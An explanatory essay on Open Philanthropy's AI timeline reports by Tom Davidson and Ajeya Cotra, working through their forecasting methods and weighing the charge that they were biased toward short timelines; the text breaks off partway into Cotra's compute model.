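# Open Philanthropy's modest AI timeline forecasts, and whether they answer the charge of bias toward short timelines

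## What did Open Philanthropy forecast about AI, and what is it accused of?

Open Philanthropy was an American grantmaking organisation that published several long reports between 2020 and 2023 on when artificial intelligence would transform the world. People who work on AI risk use "timeline" to mean a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive, usually expressed as a probability distribution over years. Two of the reports gave modest forecasts. In *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2036 at about 8%. In *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), his colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050.

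Open Philanthropy had been funding work on AI risk since 2015, and that spending is easier to justify if powerful AI is close. A sceptic may therefore suspect that its researchers, knowingly or not, built their frameworks to support short timelines they already believed in. Forecasts of an 8% chance by 2036 and of even odds by 2050 seem to count against this charge, though how much depends on exactly what it alleges.

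### The organisation and its new name

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), but Good Ventures remained its main funder. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give more than $4 billion to causes as varied as malaria vaccines, housing reform and AI safety.

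Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, for reasons unrelated to AI forecasts. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), many outsiders treated "Open Philanthropy" as another name for Good Ventures, just as the staff were starting to direct serious money for other donors (over $100 million in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025). People also kept confusing it with better-known organisations. The word "Open" was also out of date. In 2014 it referred partly to an unusual degree of transparency, when staff published notes from nearly every conversation they had with an expert, but they stopped doing this as the organisation grew. The timeline reports all came out under the old name.

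### Why a funder wanted dates

Coefficient Giving chooses causes by their importance, their neglectedness and how much progress money can buy. When transformative AI will arrive affects all three. If it is a century off, later donors will have time to deal with it and will know far more about it. Open Philanthropy's 2024 guide to its staff's writing on AI introduced the timeline reports as attempts to answer the natural question "by when?", whether in ten years or in a hundred.

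In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it for many years, argued publicly that transformative AI had a better than 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He added that AI risk would probably have remained a focus area without that belief, though at a lower priority. One participant quoted this passage in the long discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk. The passage matters for the charge of bias because it shows that Open Philanthropy was betting money on the question before it did the research. Karnofsky had committed to a number four years before Cotra's report. The passage also shows that the grants could be justified without a median forecast in the 2020s, because a one in ten chance within twenty years was enough.

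Scott Alexander, a blogger outside Open Philanthropy, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) that the funder had $20 billion, probably most of the money in the field, and wanted to get its decisions right, so it asked Cotra for a report on when human-level AI would arrive. She called the 169-page report informal.

Her report was one of a set of studies known inside the organisation as worldview investigations. Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 how much computing power would match a human brain. Cotra asked how much computation it might take to train a transformative system, and when somebody could afford it given better algorithms, cheaper hardware and bigger budgets. Davidson wrote two reports in 2021, one on whether advanced AI could make economies grow ten times faster and the one that produced the 8% figure. In 2023 he modelled how quickly AI would go from automating 20%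 of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post recalled that each investigation took more than a year and ended with a slow expert review.

People disagree about whether the forecasts were the organisation's own. Open Philanthropy wrote in its guide that it had no institutional view on AI and that its staff often disagreed. Anticipating that sort of disclaimer, Yudkowsky said staff had told him in person that Cotra's report was representative, and that applicants for funding should expect decisions to rest on roughly such views. Another participant, with some inside knowledge of the organisation, agreed that "about 30 years" fairly summarised its median around 2020, but said this left out a lot of detail.

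### What the forecasts are forecasts of

Davidson and Cotra forecast different events. Davidson forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Cotra forecast transformative AI (TAI), which is software with an impact as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. She measured that impact by economic growth, which sped up about tenfold during that revolution. The world economy now grows by 2 to 3% a year, so software counts as TAI if it could raise growth to 20 to 30%, assuming people used it wherever it was profitable. Raising annual growth from 3% to 25% would cut the time the economy takes to double from about 23 years to about three.

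AGI could arrive years before TAI. Suppose that in 2035 a company finishes a program that does any desk job as well as a human, for the price of a human wage, and that the world's chips can run ten million copies of it. That program would be AGI, but the copies would add only about 0.3% to a world workforce of roughly 3.5 billion, and they couldn't do physical work, so growth would barely rise. Growth couldn't reach 25% until someone made the program far cheaper to run or built many more chips, power stations and robots. If that took until 2043, forecasts of 2035 for AGI and 2043 for TAI would both be exactly right.

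Smaller differences in wording can also shift forecast dates by decades. In Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* (2024), Qureshi pointed to three surveys of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts. Researchers estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when people could build machines to do so for any occupation. Although the two questions are similar, the dates to which researchers gave even odds were more than 60 years apart in all three surveys.

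The median of a forecast is the year by which it gives a 50% chance that the event has happened. It doesn't show how the probability is spread across earlier and later years. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* (2022), a volunteer review, reports that Cotra's best guess combined a median of 2050 with an 18% chance of TAI by 2036. A prior is the probability someone holds before taking a given body of evidence into account. For example, a doctor who knows that one patient in a hundred has a certain disease starts from 1%, then looks at the test.

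One can forecast from the outside view or the inside view. To guess when a kitchen renovation will finish, one can ask how long other people's kitchens took (outside view) or go through the plumber's and electrician's schedules (inside view). Davidson took the outside view, looking at the record of other ambitious research efforts and setting aside almost everything particular to AI. Cotra took the inside view and modelled what training such a system would require.

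The charge also depends heavily on what "short" means. Here a timeline is short if its median falls within about 15 years of the date of the forecast, and very short if it falls within about five. Neither report's forecast is close to short by this definition. But Convergence Analysis also offers a looser test, under which someone "takes short timelines seriously" by giving them a probability above, say, 5 or 10%. Davidson's 2021 report gave a probability of 8% by 2036, exactly 15 years later, which is above the lower threshold but below the higher one. The same number can therefore count as a sceptical forecast or as support for taking short timelines seriously, so people who argue about the charge can easily misunderstand each other.

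### Four versions of the charge

"Built to confirm short timelines" can mean several things, and they differ in how much bad faith they allege. From the strongest to the weakest:

1. The researchers chose the conclusion in advance and built a model to deliver it.
2. They built the model honestly, but its adjustable inputs drifted toward values that gave the answer they already believed.
3. They came from a community that already expected AI soon, so their choice of question and method leaned that way before anyone entered a number.
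4. The method produces a noticeable near-term probability whatever the evidence, so getting one from it tells us little.

No named critic appears to have made the strongest accusation, that Open Philanthropy fixed on short timelines and then commissioned models to match. Yudkowsky, who makes the harshest attack, argues instead that the organisation's timelines were much too long, that it reached them by invalid reasoning, and that these timelines determined funding and crowded out saner views. He calls the beliefs "ultimately self-serving". He says staff arrived at opinions that would win approval from the people they cared about, and that forecasting imminent AI drew contempt before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Even he does not allege a plot. He describes "very earnest people" who failed to form beliefs free of influence from funders and friends, and who did not know that doing so was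 hard.

Some of the replies address whether the organisation adjusted its publications to what was socially acceptable. Davidson's 2023 model implied considerably shorter timelines than Cotra's and appeared two months after ChatGPT, so a cynic could suspect that the report was held back until it was safe to publish. A participant who had done much of the engineering for it replied that the basic model was in a spreadsheet by December 2021 and that the report was all but final before ChatGPT's release. Another recalled asking someone at Open Philanthropy for their opinion, which they declined to give because the staff did not want grantees to shape their views to the funder's. Both accounts come from people who were close to the organisation and deserve the usual caution, though the claim about the spreadsheet is specific enough that posting a false version would be risky.

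Open Philanthropy also offered first prizes of $50,000 in a contest for new considerations that might change its views on the timeline to TAI and the risk of catastrophe. The contest drew 135 entries (Schukraft 2023). One complaint in the discussion under Yudkowsky's post was that the prizes predictably went to people arguing for longer timelines and lower risk. If that is right, it would be surprising for an organisation set on short timelines, but the contest came after the reports and so is little evidence of how they were built.

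The accusation of drifting inputs doesn't require anyone to have been dishonest. A model like Cotra's has many inputs that nobody can measure well. A researcher who gets a strange answer rechecks the assumptions, and one who gets a sensible answer stops checking, so the result moves toward whatever seemed sensible to begin with. Cotra's model left room for this. According to the red-team review, the inputs Cotra considered defensible gave medians from 2040 to 2090, and a chance of TAI by 2036 from 2% to 45%. Yudkowsky's story about contemptuous looks describes this kind of drift, but toward later dates. No named critic seems to have argued that Open Philanthropy's inputs drifted toward earlier ones. The closest criticism is a general one in *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* (2026), an Effective Altruism Forum post that faults recent short AGI forecasts for relying on narrative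 and "ad-hoc predictive models" instead of evidence.

Two published works support the version of the charge about community, though both address a whole field and neither alleges that anyone rigged a model. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) treats the overlapping groups interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), the long-term future and the risk of human extinction as a single community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. In this account, four activities sustain the community: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. Each brings in people and produces claims that bring in more people. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a related complaint, that researchers worried about AI built an intellectual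 world outside the universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks.

Karnofsky had raised part of this worry himself. In the 2016 post, quoted in the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, he said the technical advisers he had talked to most about AI were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. He warned that they were not a representative sample of researchers and that relying on them carried risks. The red-team reviewers noted that when he later set out the case for his own timelines, six of the nine pieces in his summary table still came from Open Philanthropy. They nonetheless judged his forecast reasonable and his sources fairly representative of the best available evidence.

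Two sources on forecasting describe how a community like this can reach a mistaken consensus even if no individual model is biased. Convergence Analysis found that most recent medians fell 10 to 40 years ahead, but advised caution about the agreement for two reasons. The first is Platt's Law, the half-serious observation that forecasters put human-level AI about thirty years away whenever they are asked. A 2050 median published in 2020 fits it exactly. The second is the information cascade, in which people adopt a view because others hold it, and those who come later count each adopter as new evidence. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that this was already happening. He wrote that few of the people who quote a timeline have worked one out themselves, and that everything the community knows might come from "the same (e.g.) ten people".

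Suppose a forecaster's median is typically off by 15 years. If ten such forecasters work independently and share no bias, the average of their medians is typically off by 15/√10 years, or a little under five. If nine of them copy the tenth, the average is still typically off by 15 years, but it looks like a consensus of ten.

This supports only a weak form of the charge. A cascade can lock in a forecast of 2050 as readily as one of 2030. One of the model answers Clarke suggests for people with no view of their own is that they defer to Cotra, since she seems to have thought about it most. People who copied Cotra after 2020 cannot have biased her report, but they can make later agreement with it look like independent confirmation.

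The remaining complaint is about method, not anyone's conduct. Some forecasting methods can hardly produce a very low probability. Suppose a forecaster knows only that people have tried and failed to build AGI for some decades, and settles on a 1-in-200 chance of success each year. Over 15 years that comes to about 7%. To get below 1%, the forecaster would have to put the yearly chance below about 1 in 1,500, which is a confident estimate to make from so little information. A critic can then say that the noticeable probability came mostly from the set-up rather than from facts about AI.

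No named critic seems to have explicitly made this criticism of Davidson's report, but people have said similar things about Cotra's. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post used likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. He argued that we should expect to see shaky arguments for many different years no matter when AGI will arrive, so a shaky argument for 2050 should barely move anyone toward 2050. He was replying to someone who had called Cotra's approach the worst form of timelines prediction except for all the others. That commenter thought even a wild argument with some connection to reality could justify a large update for a person who started with almost no information.

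A commenter under Clarke's post objected that Cotra had not tested her framework on the past. He argued that it would have overestimated the computation needed for machine vision or language by orders of magnitude. Another commenter thought the framework fitted the past reasonably well, but agreed that Cotra's estimates of the computation required were far too high, an error that would make her forecast too late.

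## How does the semi-informative priors report reach about 8% by 2036?

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) considers someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded AI as a field. Once a year, this person learns only how many people work on AI, how much computation those people use, and whether AGI exists yet. Davidson asked what probability this person should give, in 2021, to AGI arriving by 2036 (the year Karnofsky had used in 2016). His answer was about 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

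This is a deliberately strict version of the outside view, and Davidson meant the result only as a prior. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, enters the calculation as roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) at a cost of $4.6 million, with no account of what it could do. The method also leaves out expert surveys, comparisons between machines and people, and any guess at what fraction of the work remains. Davidson even excluded the argument that AGI couldn't arrive before 2023 because existing systems were still some way from it.

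### Laplace's rule gives 20%

The method builds on a problem posed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all someone knows is that it has risen on each of the last N days. He assumed that the chance of a sunrise is unknown but the same every day, and that before the first day every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The answer is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). The same number comes from adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and taking the fraction of days with a sunrise. These imaginary days are called virtual observations.

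To apply the rule to AGI, treat each year of research since 1956 as a trial. All 64 trials up to 2020 failed. Adding one virtual success and one virtual failure makes one success in 66, so the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/66. If that year fails too, the chance for the year after is 1/67, and so on. The chance that all 16 years up to 2036 fail is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

or about 80%, which leaves 20% for AGI. (The product as Davidson wrote it runs one factor too far, to 81/82, but this makes no difference at his rounding.)

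Davidson rejected the 20% for two reasons. First, using Laplace's rule, the Dartmouth researchers would have expected AGI within a year with 50% probability and within ten years with 91%. Ambitious research almost never succeeds that fast, and a rule that starts with such high probabilities still gives one that is too high after 64 failures. Second, the answer depends on the length of a trial, because the rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success however long it is. The 91% assumes one-year trials, but the probability over the same ten years is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

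### Four inputs and a formula

Davidson kept Laplace's machinery but made four of its settings adjustable:

- The first-trial probability is the chance that the first trial succeeds, as judged before anyone has tried. Laplace's rule sets it to 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and then 100 trials fail. With one virtual success the estimate halves to 1/200. With ten it hardly moves, ending at 1/110, and with a tenth of one it collapses to 1/1100. Davidson thought values from 0.5 to 1 gave sensible reactions, and mostly used 1.
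- The start date is when failures begin to count. He mostly used 1956.
- The definition of a trial can be a calendar year, or a given amount of growth in research effort or computation.

With one virtual success, the arithmetic is short. Call the first-trial probability p. After m failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(1/p + m), so the chance that it fails is (1/p + m − 1)/(1/p + m). To find the chance that the next n trials all fail, multiply n of these fractions together, with m going up by one each time. Each denominator cancels the numerator that follows it, which leaves

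(1/p + m − 1)/(1/p + m + n − 1).

Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one success in the next n trials:

n/(1/p + m + n − 1).

With m = 64 and n = 16, Laplace's p = 1/2 gives 16/(2 + 64 + 15) = 16/81, or about 20%, as before. Davidson's central choice, p = 1/300, gives 16/(300 + 64 + 15) = 16/379, or 4.2%. He favoured values of p between 1/1000, which gives 1.5%, and 1/100, which gives 8.9%. The formula reproduces every figure in his table of calendar-year results.

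It also shows that if p is 1/300, 64 years of failure lower the estimate only slightly. If nobody had failed yet (m = 0), the chance over 16 years would be 16/315, or 5.1%, instead of 4.2%. With Laplace's p it would be 94%, so in that case the failures are almost entirely responsible for bringing the estimate down. The familiar argument that AGI must be far off because people have tried for so long therefore gets little support. Davidson concluded that a figure below about 5% has to come mainly from believing, before any research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

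His own central value, p = 1/300, is already quite pessimistic in this sense. It puts the median 299 years after 1956. Given the failures up to 2020, the median moves to 363 years after 2020, in the late 24th century.

### Where 1 in 300 comes from

The result of the calendar-year version depends almost entirely on p, which nobody can observe. Davidson estimated p from four reference classes (groups of past or present cases that resemble AGI in some respect) and warned that the resulting arguments were all fairly weak.

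He most trusted the class of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build. He listed 11 such achievements, with a median completion time of 75 years. Lists like this leave out the fields that failed, so he also made a conservative estimate of a 25% chance of success within 100 years of effort, which corresponds to p = 1/300. An optimistic estimate of 50% within 50 years corresponds to p = 1/50. He thought it hard to justify anything below 1/3000, which would give a serious field only about a 3% chance of reaching a central aim in a century.

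Technologies that scientists are trying to build today provide a check on the method. If ten of them would transform the world, and the method gives each a high yearly chance of success, then it predicts far more transformations than anyone expects. Davidson expected such a list to produce fewer than 0.5 transformative technologies per decade, which he used to set a ceiling of 1/100 for p. Expecting only 0.25 per decade lowers the ceiling to 1/300.

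Past technological developments suggest another upper limit on p. Suppose there have been two with an impact comparable to AGI's, and that the chance of one in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. Then p should be below about 1/130, because AGI can't be more likely than a transformative technology of any kind.

The best data come from mathematics. AI Impacts looked at how long notable conjectures stay open and found that each has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. But proving a conjecture isn't much like building AGI, and Davidson gave this class the least weight.

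He combined all this by judgement, not by formula, and said he would go with about 1/300, "perhaps higher". This is the conservative estimate from the class he trusted most. Using the mathematicians' 1/170 would have given 6.4% by 2036, and the optimistic 1/50 would have given 12%. Epoch AI's explainer *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives the first-trial probability as 4%, but that is the model's result for 2036, not its input. A first-trial probability of 4% would have produced about 15% by 2036.

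### Counting researchers instead of years

Counting each calendar year as one trial gives 1960, when a handful of people worked on AI, the same weight as 2020, when tens of thousands did. So Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI.

Why a percentage and not a fixed number of researcher-years? He started from a standard economic model of research,

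dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ,

where A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers, δ a constant, and φ a number that captures whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder. Studies of research productivity point to φ below 1. In that case A is proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)), where R is the total of researcher-years so far, and each 1% added to R raises A by the same percentage every time. If each such step in technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, then so does each 1% added to R.

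Davidson derived the first-trial probability for the new trials from the one for the old trials. American research as a whole grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. He reasoned that if AI research had grown at the same rate, counting researcher-years should give the same answer as counting calendar years. But by his preferred measure, the number of peer-reviewed papers, AI research grew by 11.4% a year over two decades.

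At 11% growth, each calendar year contains about 2.5 ordinary years' worth of trials, so the 64 failures become about 160 and the 16 years ahead become about 40 trials. The formula then gives 40/(300 + 160 + 40 − 1) = 40/499, or 8%. The probability nearly doubles because the failures and future trials both increase 2.5 times while the 300 in the denominator stays the same.

How much it rises depends on which pace counts as ordinary. A pace of 8.6%, the top of the range for individual fields, gives a result of only 5.1%.

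### Counting computation

In the third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation that anyone has used to develop an AI system. This version gives the highest probabilities because computation was growing fast. Davidson expected the price of computation to fall a hundredfold by 2036. He considered two costs for the largest training run, a conservative $100 million and an aggressive $100 billion.

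Davidson set the first-trial probability in several ways, one of which compares computation with research effort. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a fixed score on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total researcher-years roughly doubled in that period, so Davidson treated one doubling of researcher-years as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. With p = 1/300 for calendar years, this comparison gives 7% by 2036 under the low spending assumption and 13% under the high one.

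The other ways use biological estimates from his colleagues Carlsmith and Cotra. A human brain performs something like 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of 30. If AGI has even odds of arriving by the time a training run reaches that size, the chance by 2036 averages 12% across the two spending assumptions. All the processing in all nervous systems over the whole course of evolution comes to about 10⁴¹ FLOP. If AGI has even odds of arriving by that point, and the count starts only at 10²¹ FLOP (enough to run a brain for two weeks, as a minimum for debugging), the chance by 2036 is 18%.

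A last variant, which doesn't use trials, spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the 20 factors of ten between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP and leaves 20% for larger amounts. Each factor of ten gets 4%, and excluding the range that GPT-3 had already covered raises this to about 4.5%. By 2036, low spending covers another 3.3 factors of ten, which gives a 15% chance of AGI, and high spending covers 6.3, which gives 28%.

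Davidson averaged the four approaches and got 15%. He admitted that the biological estimates departed somewhat from the spirit of the exercise, since a person isolated since 1956 wouldn't have them. His forecast also shares some of these numbers with Cotra's, so the two are not fully independent.

### Other start dates, separate tasks and impossibility

The choice of 1956 as the start year matters little when p is small. With calendar years and p = 1/300, starting in 2000 (roughly when a project with $1 billion could first afford a brain's worth of computing power) raises the figure from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 1945, with the first digital computers, lowers it to 4.1%.

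If people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, they have failed for about 7,000 years, and counting all those years equally would cut the estimate to 0.2%. Davidson thought this unfair because a year in the Bronze Age contained far less technological progress than a year in the 20th century. Weighting the years by population, economic growth or technological progress makes the whole period before 1956 count as 139 to 220 modern years, and the estimate then falls only to about 3%.

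A late start matters much more in the other two versions because they count many more failures since 1956, so a late start excludes more of them. For researcher-years, moving the start to 2000 raises Davidson's high-end figure from 15% to 25%.

He also modelled AGI as a conjunction, meaning that researchers have to complete several independent tasks to achieve it. This raises the probability of AGI by 2036 slightly, from 4.2% to 5.4% with two tasks and to 6.9% with a hundred, because he held the chance of AGI within the first century of research fixed at 25%. If AGI requires many tasks, it was very unlikely in the 1950s and 60s, so more of that 25% has to fall later.

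The result also depends on not knowing how many tasks remain. Laplace's rule gives a task that is unsolved after 64 years a generous 20% chance of being solved by 2036. If three such tasks were known to remain, and they were independent, the chance of solving all three by then would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. Davidson left this out of his estimate because judging how many tasks remain requires looking at actual AI systems, which his method excludes.

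Finally, AGI might be impossible. Assigning this a 20% probability in 1956 lowers the calendar-year figure from 4.2% to 3.2%. Each year without AGI is a little more likely if AGI is impossible than if it is hard, so by 2020 the probability that it is impossible has risen to 23%. If the first-trial probability, p, is 1/10, decades of failure would be very surprising if AGI were possible, so the probability that it is impossible rises to 67%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then lower than it would be with p = 1/50. Davidson took this as another reason to avoid high values of p.

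### Combining the answers

Before the final step, Davidson's central figures were 4% for calendar years, 8% for researcher-years and 13% for computation (down from 15% after he allowed for fewer virtual successes). Their unweighted average is about 8%.

His final calculation is more careful but gives about the same result. He gave each version an initial weight, reserved some weight for AGI being impossible, and then adjusted the weights according to the probability each had assigned to there being no AGI by 2020. If two versions start with equal weight, and one assigned this outcome a 50% chance while the other assigned it 25%, the first ends up with two thirds of their combined weight. The table shows the inputs to his low, central and high estimates.

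| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (calendar year) | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a late start date | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **AGI by 2036** | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| **AGI by 2100** | 5% | 20% | 35% |

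The central figure is 7.5% before rounding. The low end of the 1% to 18% range combines several pessimistic inputs and the high end several optimistic ones, so the range isn't a statistical confidence interval. Davidson considered both ends quite extreme. He set the weights by intuition and built an online tool so that readers could enter their own.

The central estimate gives 8% to the first 16 years and only another 12 points to the next 64. Epoch AI put the figure for 2050 at about 11%, with the median somewhere after 2100. The curve flattens because Davidson assumed that inputs would grow more slowly after 2036, which means fewer trials per year and so a lower chance of AGI each year. He had the number of researchers growing by 11% a year until 2036 and by 4% after that, and spending on the largest training run rising to $1 billion by 2036 and then staying there.

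### Which choices raised the figure and which lowered it

The report's largest adjustment lowered its estimate. Laplace's rule, a standard tool that others had already applied to AGI, gave 20%, and replacing the rule's first-trial probability cut this to 4%. Treating the rapid growth of research and computation as extra chances of success then raised the estimate to 8%.

| Choice | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
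|---|---|
| First-trial probability of 1/300 instead of Laplace's 1/2 | 20% → 4.2% |
| First-trial probability of 1/300 instead of the optimistic 1/50 | 12% → 4.2% |
| Starting with 20% on AGI being impossible instead of 0% | 4.2% → 3.2% |
| One virtual success instead of half of one | 3.6% → 4.2% |
| Counting researcher-years instead of calendar years | 4.2% → 7.9% |
| Counting computation instead of calendar years | 4.2% → 15% |
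| Not ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 | 4.6% → 8.0% |

The last row comes from a caveat near the end of the report. If someone looked at the AI of 2021 and felt sure that AGI was at least five years away, they could add that to the model, and the central estimate would drop to 4.6%. For this reason, Davidson listed overly high near-term probabilities among his framework's weaknesses. The headline number therefore includes several percentage points for years in which he thought current systems might rule AGI out.

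His range may also be biased in the other direction. In an online discussion of the report, he conceded that knowing AGI hadn't arrived might have influenced his choice of first-trial probability, which is supposed to be set without considering the failures. If so, he counted the failures twice, which makes his range too low.

Laplace's 1/2 is hard to defend given what it implies about 1957. The choices of growth rate for an ordinary research field and weight on computation are much more open. With no weight on computation and an ordinary growth rate of 8.6%, the average of the two remaining versions would be a little under 5%.

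### Does a "first trial" have a probability?

The strongest technical objection came from a commenter under *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, the LessWrong version of the same explainer. He thought it absurd to treat the history of a technology as a series of trials with a constant chance of success. In his view, the earliest attempts at any invention had practically no chance, and later ones had hardly more, until the necessary knowledge and materials came together and success became almost inevitable. He didn't think it made sense to talk about a clear-cut "first trial", let alone to give it a probability that affects all later ones.

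Another participant answered that innovation often does look like a lottery. Thomas Edison tested thousands of plant materials as filaments for his light bulb, and each had about the same small chance of working until he found one that did. The critic replied that Edison's search was only the last stage of the invention. Thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light. By Edison's time there had been decades of working prototypes, and the first patent was about 40 years old. A constant chance of success might describe Edison's search, but not the whole span of attempts, which Davidson's model has to cover.

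Davidson had anticipated much of this. He answered that one can move the start date to a time when success had become possible, say 1966, or use the version with many tasks, in which the early chances are close to zero. He also simulated a model whose steps have to come one after another, and after about 50 years its yearly chance of success was within a factor of two of the simple model's. His most general answer is to drop the trials and treat the model as a curve that spreads probability over the total amount of effort AGI might require. On that reading, 1/300 is shorthand for "a 25% chance within the first century of work". He argued that any reasonable curve that keeps this 25% chance will give a similar figure for 2036, again within a factor of two.

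This makes the first-trial probability meaningful. Someone can think that a serious field has a one in four chance of reaching its goal in a hundred years without believing that AGI had a 1 in 300 chance in 1957. But the 8% estimate is still imprecise. A factor of two either way gives a range of 4% to 16%, even before accounting for doubt about the inputs.

The factor of two also holds only if nothing makes 2020 to 2036 special, as Davidson said. The critic's account of the light bulb implies that *some* short period is very special, namely the one in which the prerequisites fall into place. Whether the 2020s are that period depends on the state of the technology. Someone who doesn't know that state has to spread the probability out, as Davidson did, but someone who does can make a much better estimate, which could be higher or lower than his model's.

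He dealt with two further objections more briefly. One was that the method would also give a noticeable probability to finding the philosopher's stone. He thought it would not, since alchemy has a much earlier start date, very few people work on it now, and there is a far stronger case that it is impossible. The other was that the method would give the same forecast for an easier or harder goal than AGI. He partly agreed, because the reference classes are so vague that a small change in the definition of AGI would probably not change the inputs.

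### What the academic reviewers said

Davidson published three academic reviews alongside the report, with his replies. *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), by the economist Robin Hanson, begins by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state all their key assumptions in the opening pages, with papers that scatter them throughout and make readers search for them. This is a fair warning about Davidson's report. For example, the assumed growth rate of an ordinary field moves the researcher-year result from 5% to 8%, but it appears well into the sixth section.

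Davidson defended the use of repeated trials at greatest length in reply to the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who wrote the second review. Reviewers also proposed other reference classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, and the time from the first idea of a technology to its realisation, as with computers from Babbage to Turing. Davidson wasn't sure what first-trial probabilities these would suggest.

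Joe Halpern, a computer scientist, called the report the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI will arrive, but said he wouldn't bet money on its conclusions. He thought its estimate was probably as reasonable as any other if one had to give a single number. But he suspected that ten smart people in a room would think of relevant factors the model lacked, such as a government hostile to AI research, or a country that attacks a rival to stop it from getting AGI first. He also thought the report gave too little attention to breakthroughs that come in sequence, since each would change the odds of the next.

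Halpern's main complaint was about reducing everything to one probability. An 8% that comes from averaging conflicting models is different from an 8% that everyone agrees on, and he thought a decision-maker should be able to tell them apart. The reply to his review illustrates why with a toy example in which spending on AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far off, while not spending is worth 1 either way. Five models have equal weight, and only one predicts that AGI is near. On average, spending is worth 3/5 and not spending is worth 1, so a funder who goes by the average doesn't spend. Halpern preferred a rule that limits how much one can regret a decision. A funder who spends can regret it by at most 1, while one who doesn't can regret it by 2, so under his rule the funder should spend, even though four of the five models predict that AGI is far off.

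## How does the biological anchors report reach a median near 2050?

Cotra took the inside view and assumed that someone could create transformative AI by training one very large neural network, a program that learns by adjusting many internal numbers (its parameters) through trial and error. Her spreadsheet gave a 50% chance that somebody could afford the computation by 2053, a date she rounded to 2050.

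She shared the work in 2020 as a *Draft report on AI timelines*, warning that the numbers were "very much in flux" and asking readers not to spread the main graphs on social media. In 2021 she told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that she had left it as a draft partly because she was sick of it. Some people she respected also feared that an official-looking version would attract more investment in AI.

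For each future year, Cotra compared the computation that a training run would need with the computation that the biggest spender could afford. A run becomes affordable when

C / a ≤ h × s,

where C is the FLOP needed with 2020 methods, a is the factor by which better algorithms have cut that need, h is the FLOP that a dollar buys, and s is the most that anyone will spend on one run. She used a single best guess per year for a, h and s, but a wide probability distribution for C. The chance that TAI is affordable by a given year is the share of that distribution below a × h × s. Most of the report is about C.

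### From a brain to a training run

Cotra started from the human brain because it shows that general intelligence is possible. Carlsmith had estimated that the brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between neurons), that each fires about once a second, and that each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP. That comes to roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, though the true value could easily be a hundred times higher or lower.

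An artificial system might be more or less efficient than a brain. Human devices often do worse than natural ones. A camera, for example, is bulkier than an eye and takes more resources to make. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Cotra, found that human devices typically used energy 100 to 1,000 times less efficiently than their natural counterparts. But a transformative model wouldn't need every human ability, and Cotra thought this might reduce the computation required by a factor of ten. She settled by intuition on a model that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times the estimate for the brain.

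As a check, she compared existing systems with animals. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, uses about as much computation as a bee's brain, and she found it reasonable to call it about as sophisticated as a bee. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he had no idea what this meant, because AlphaStar and bees do such different things.

Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Rohin Shah, who edited a newsletter on AI alignment, explained Cotra's reasoning in a long comment under the *Draft report on AI timelines*:

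1. A network of this size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, some 1,700 times as many as GPT-3.
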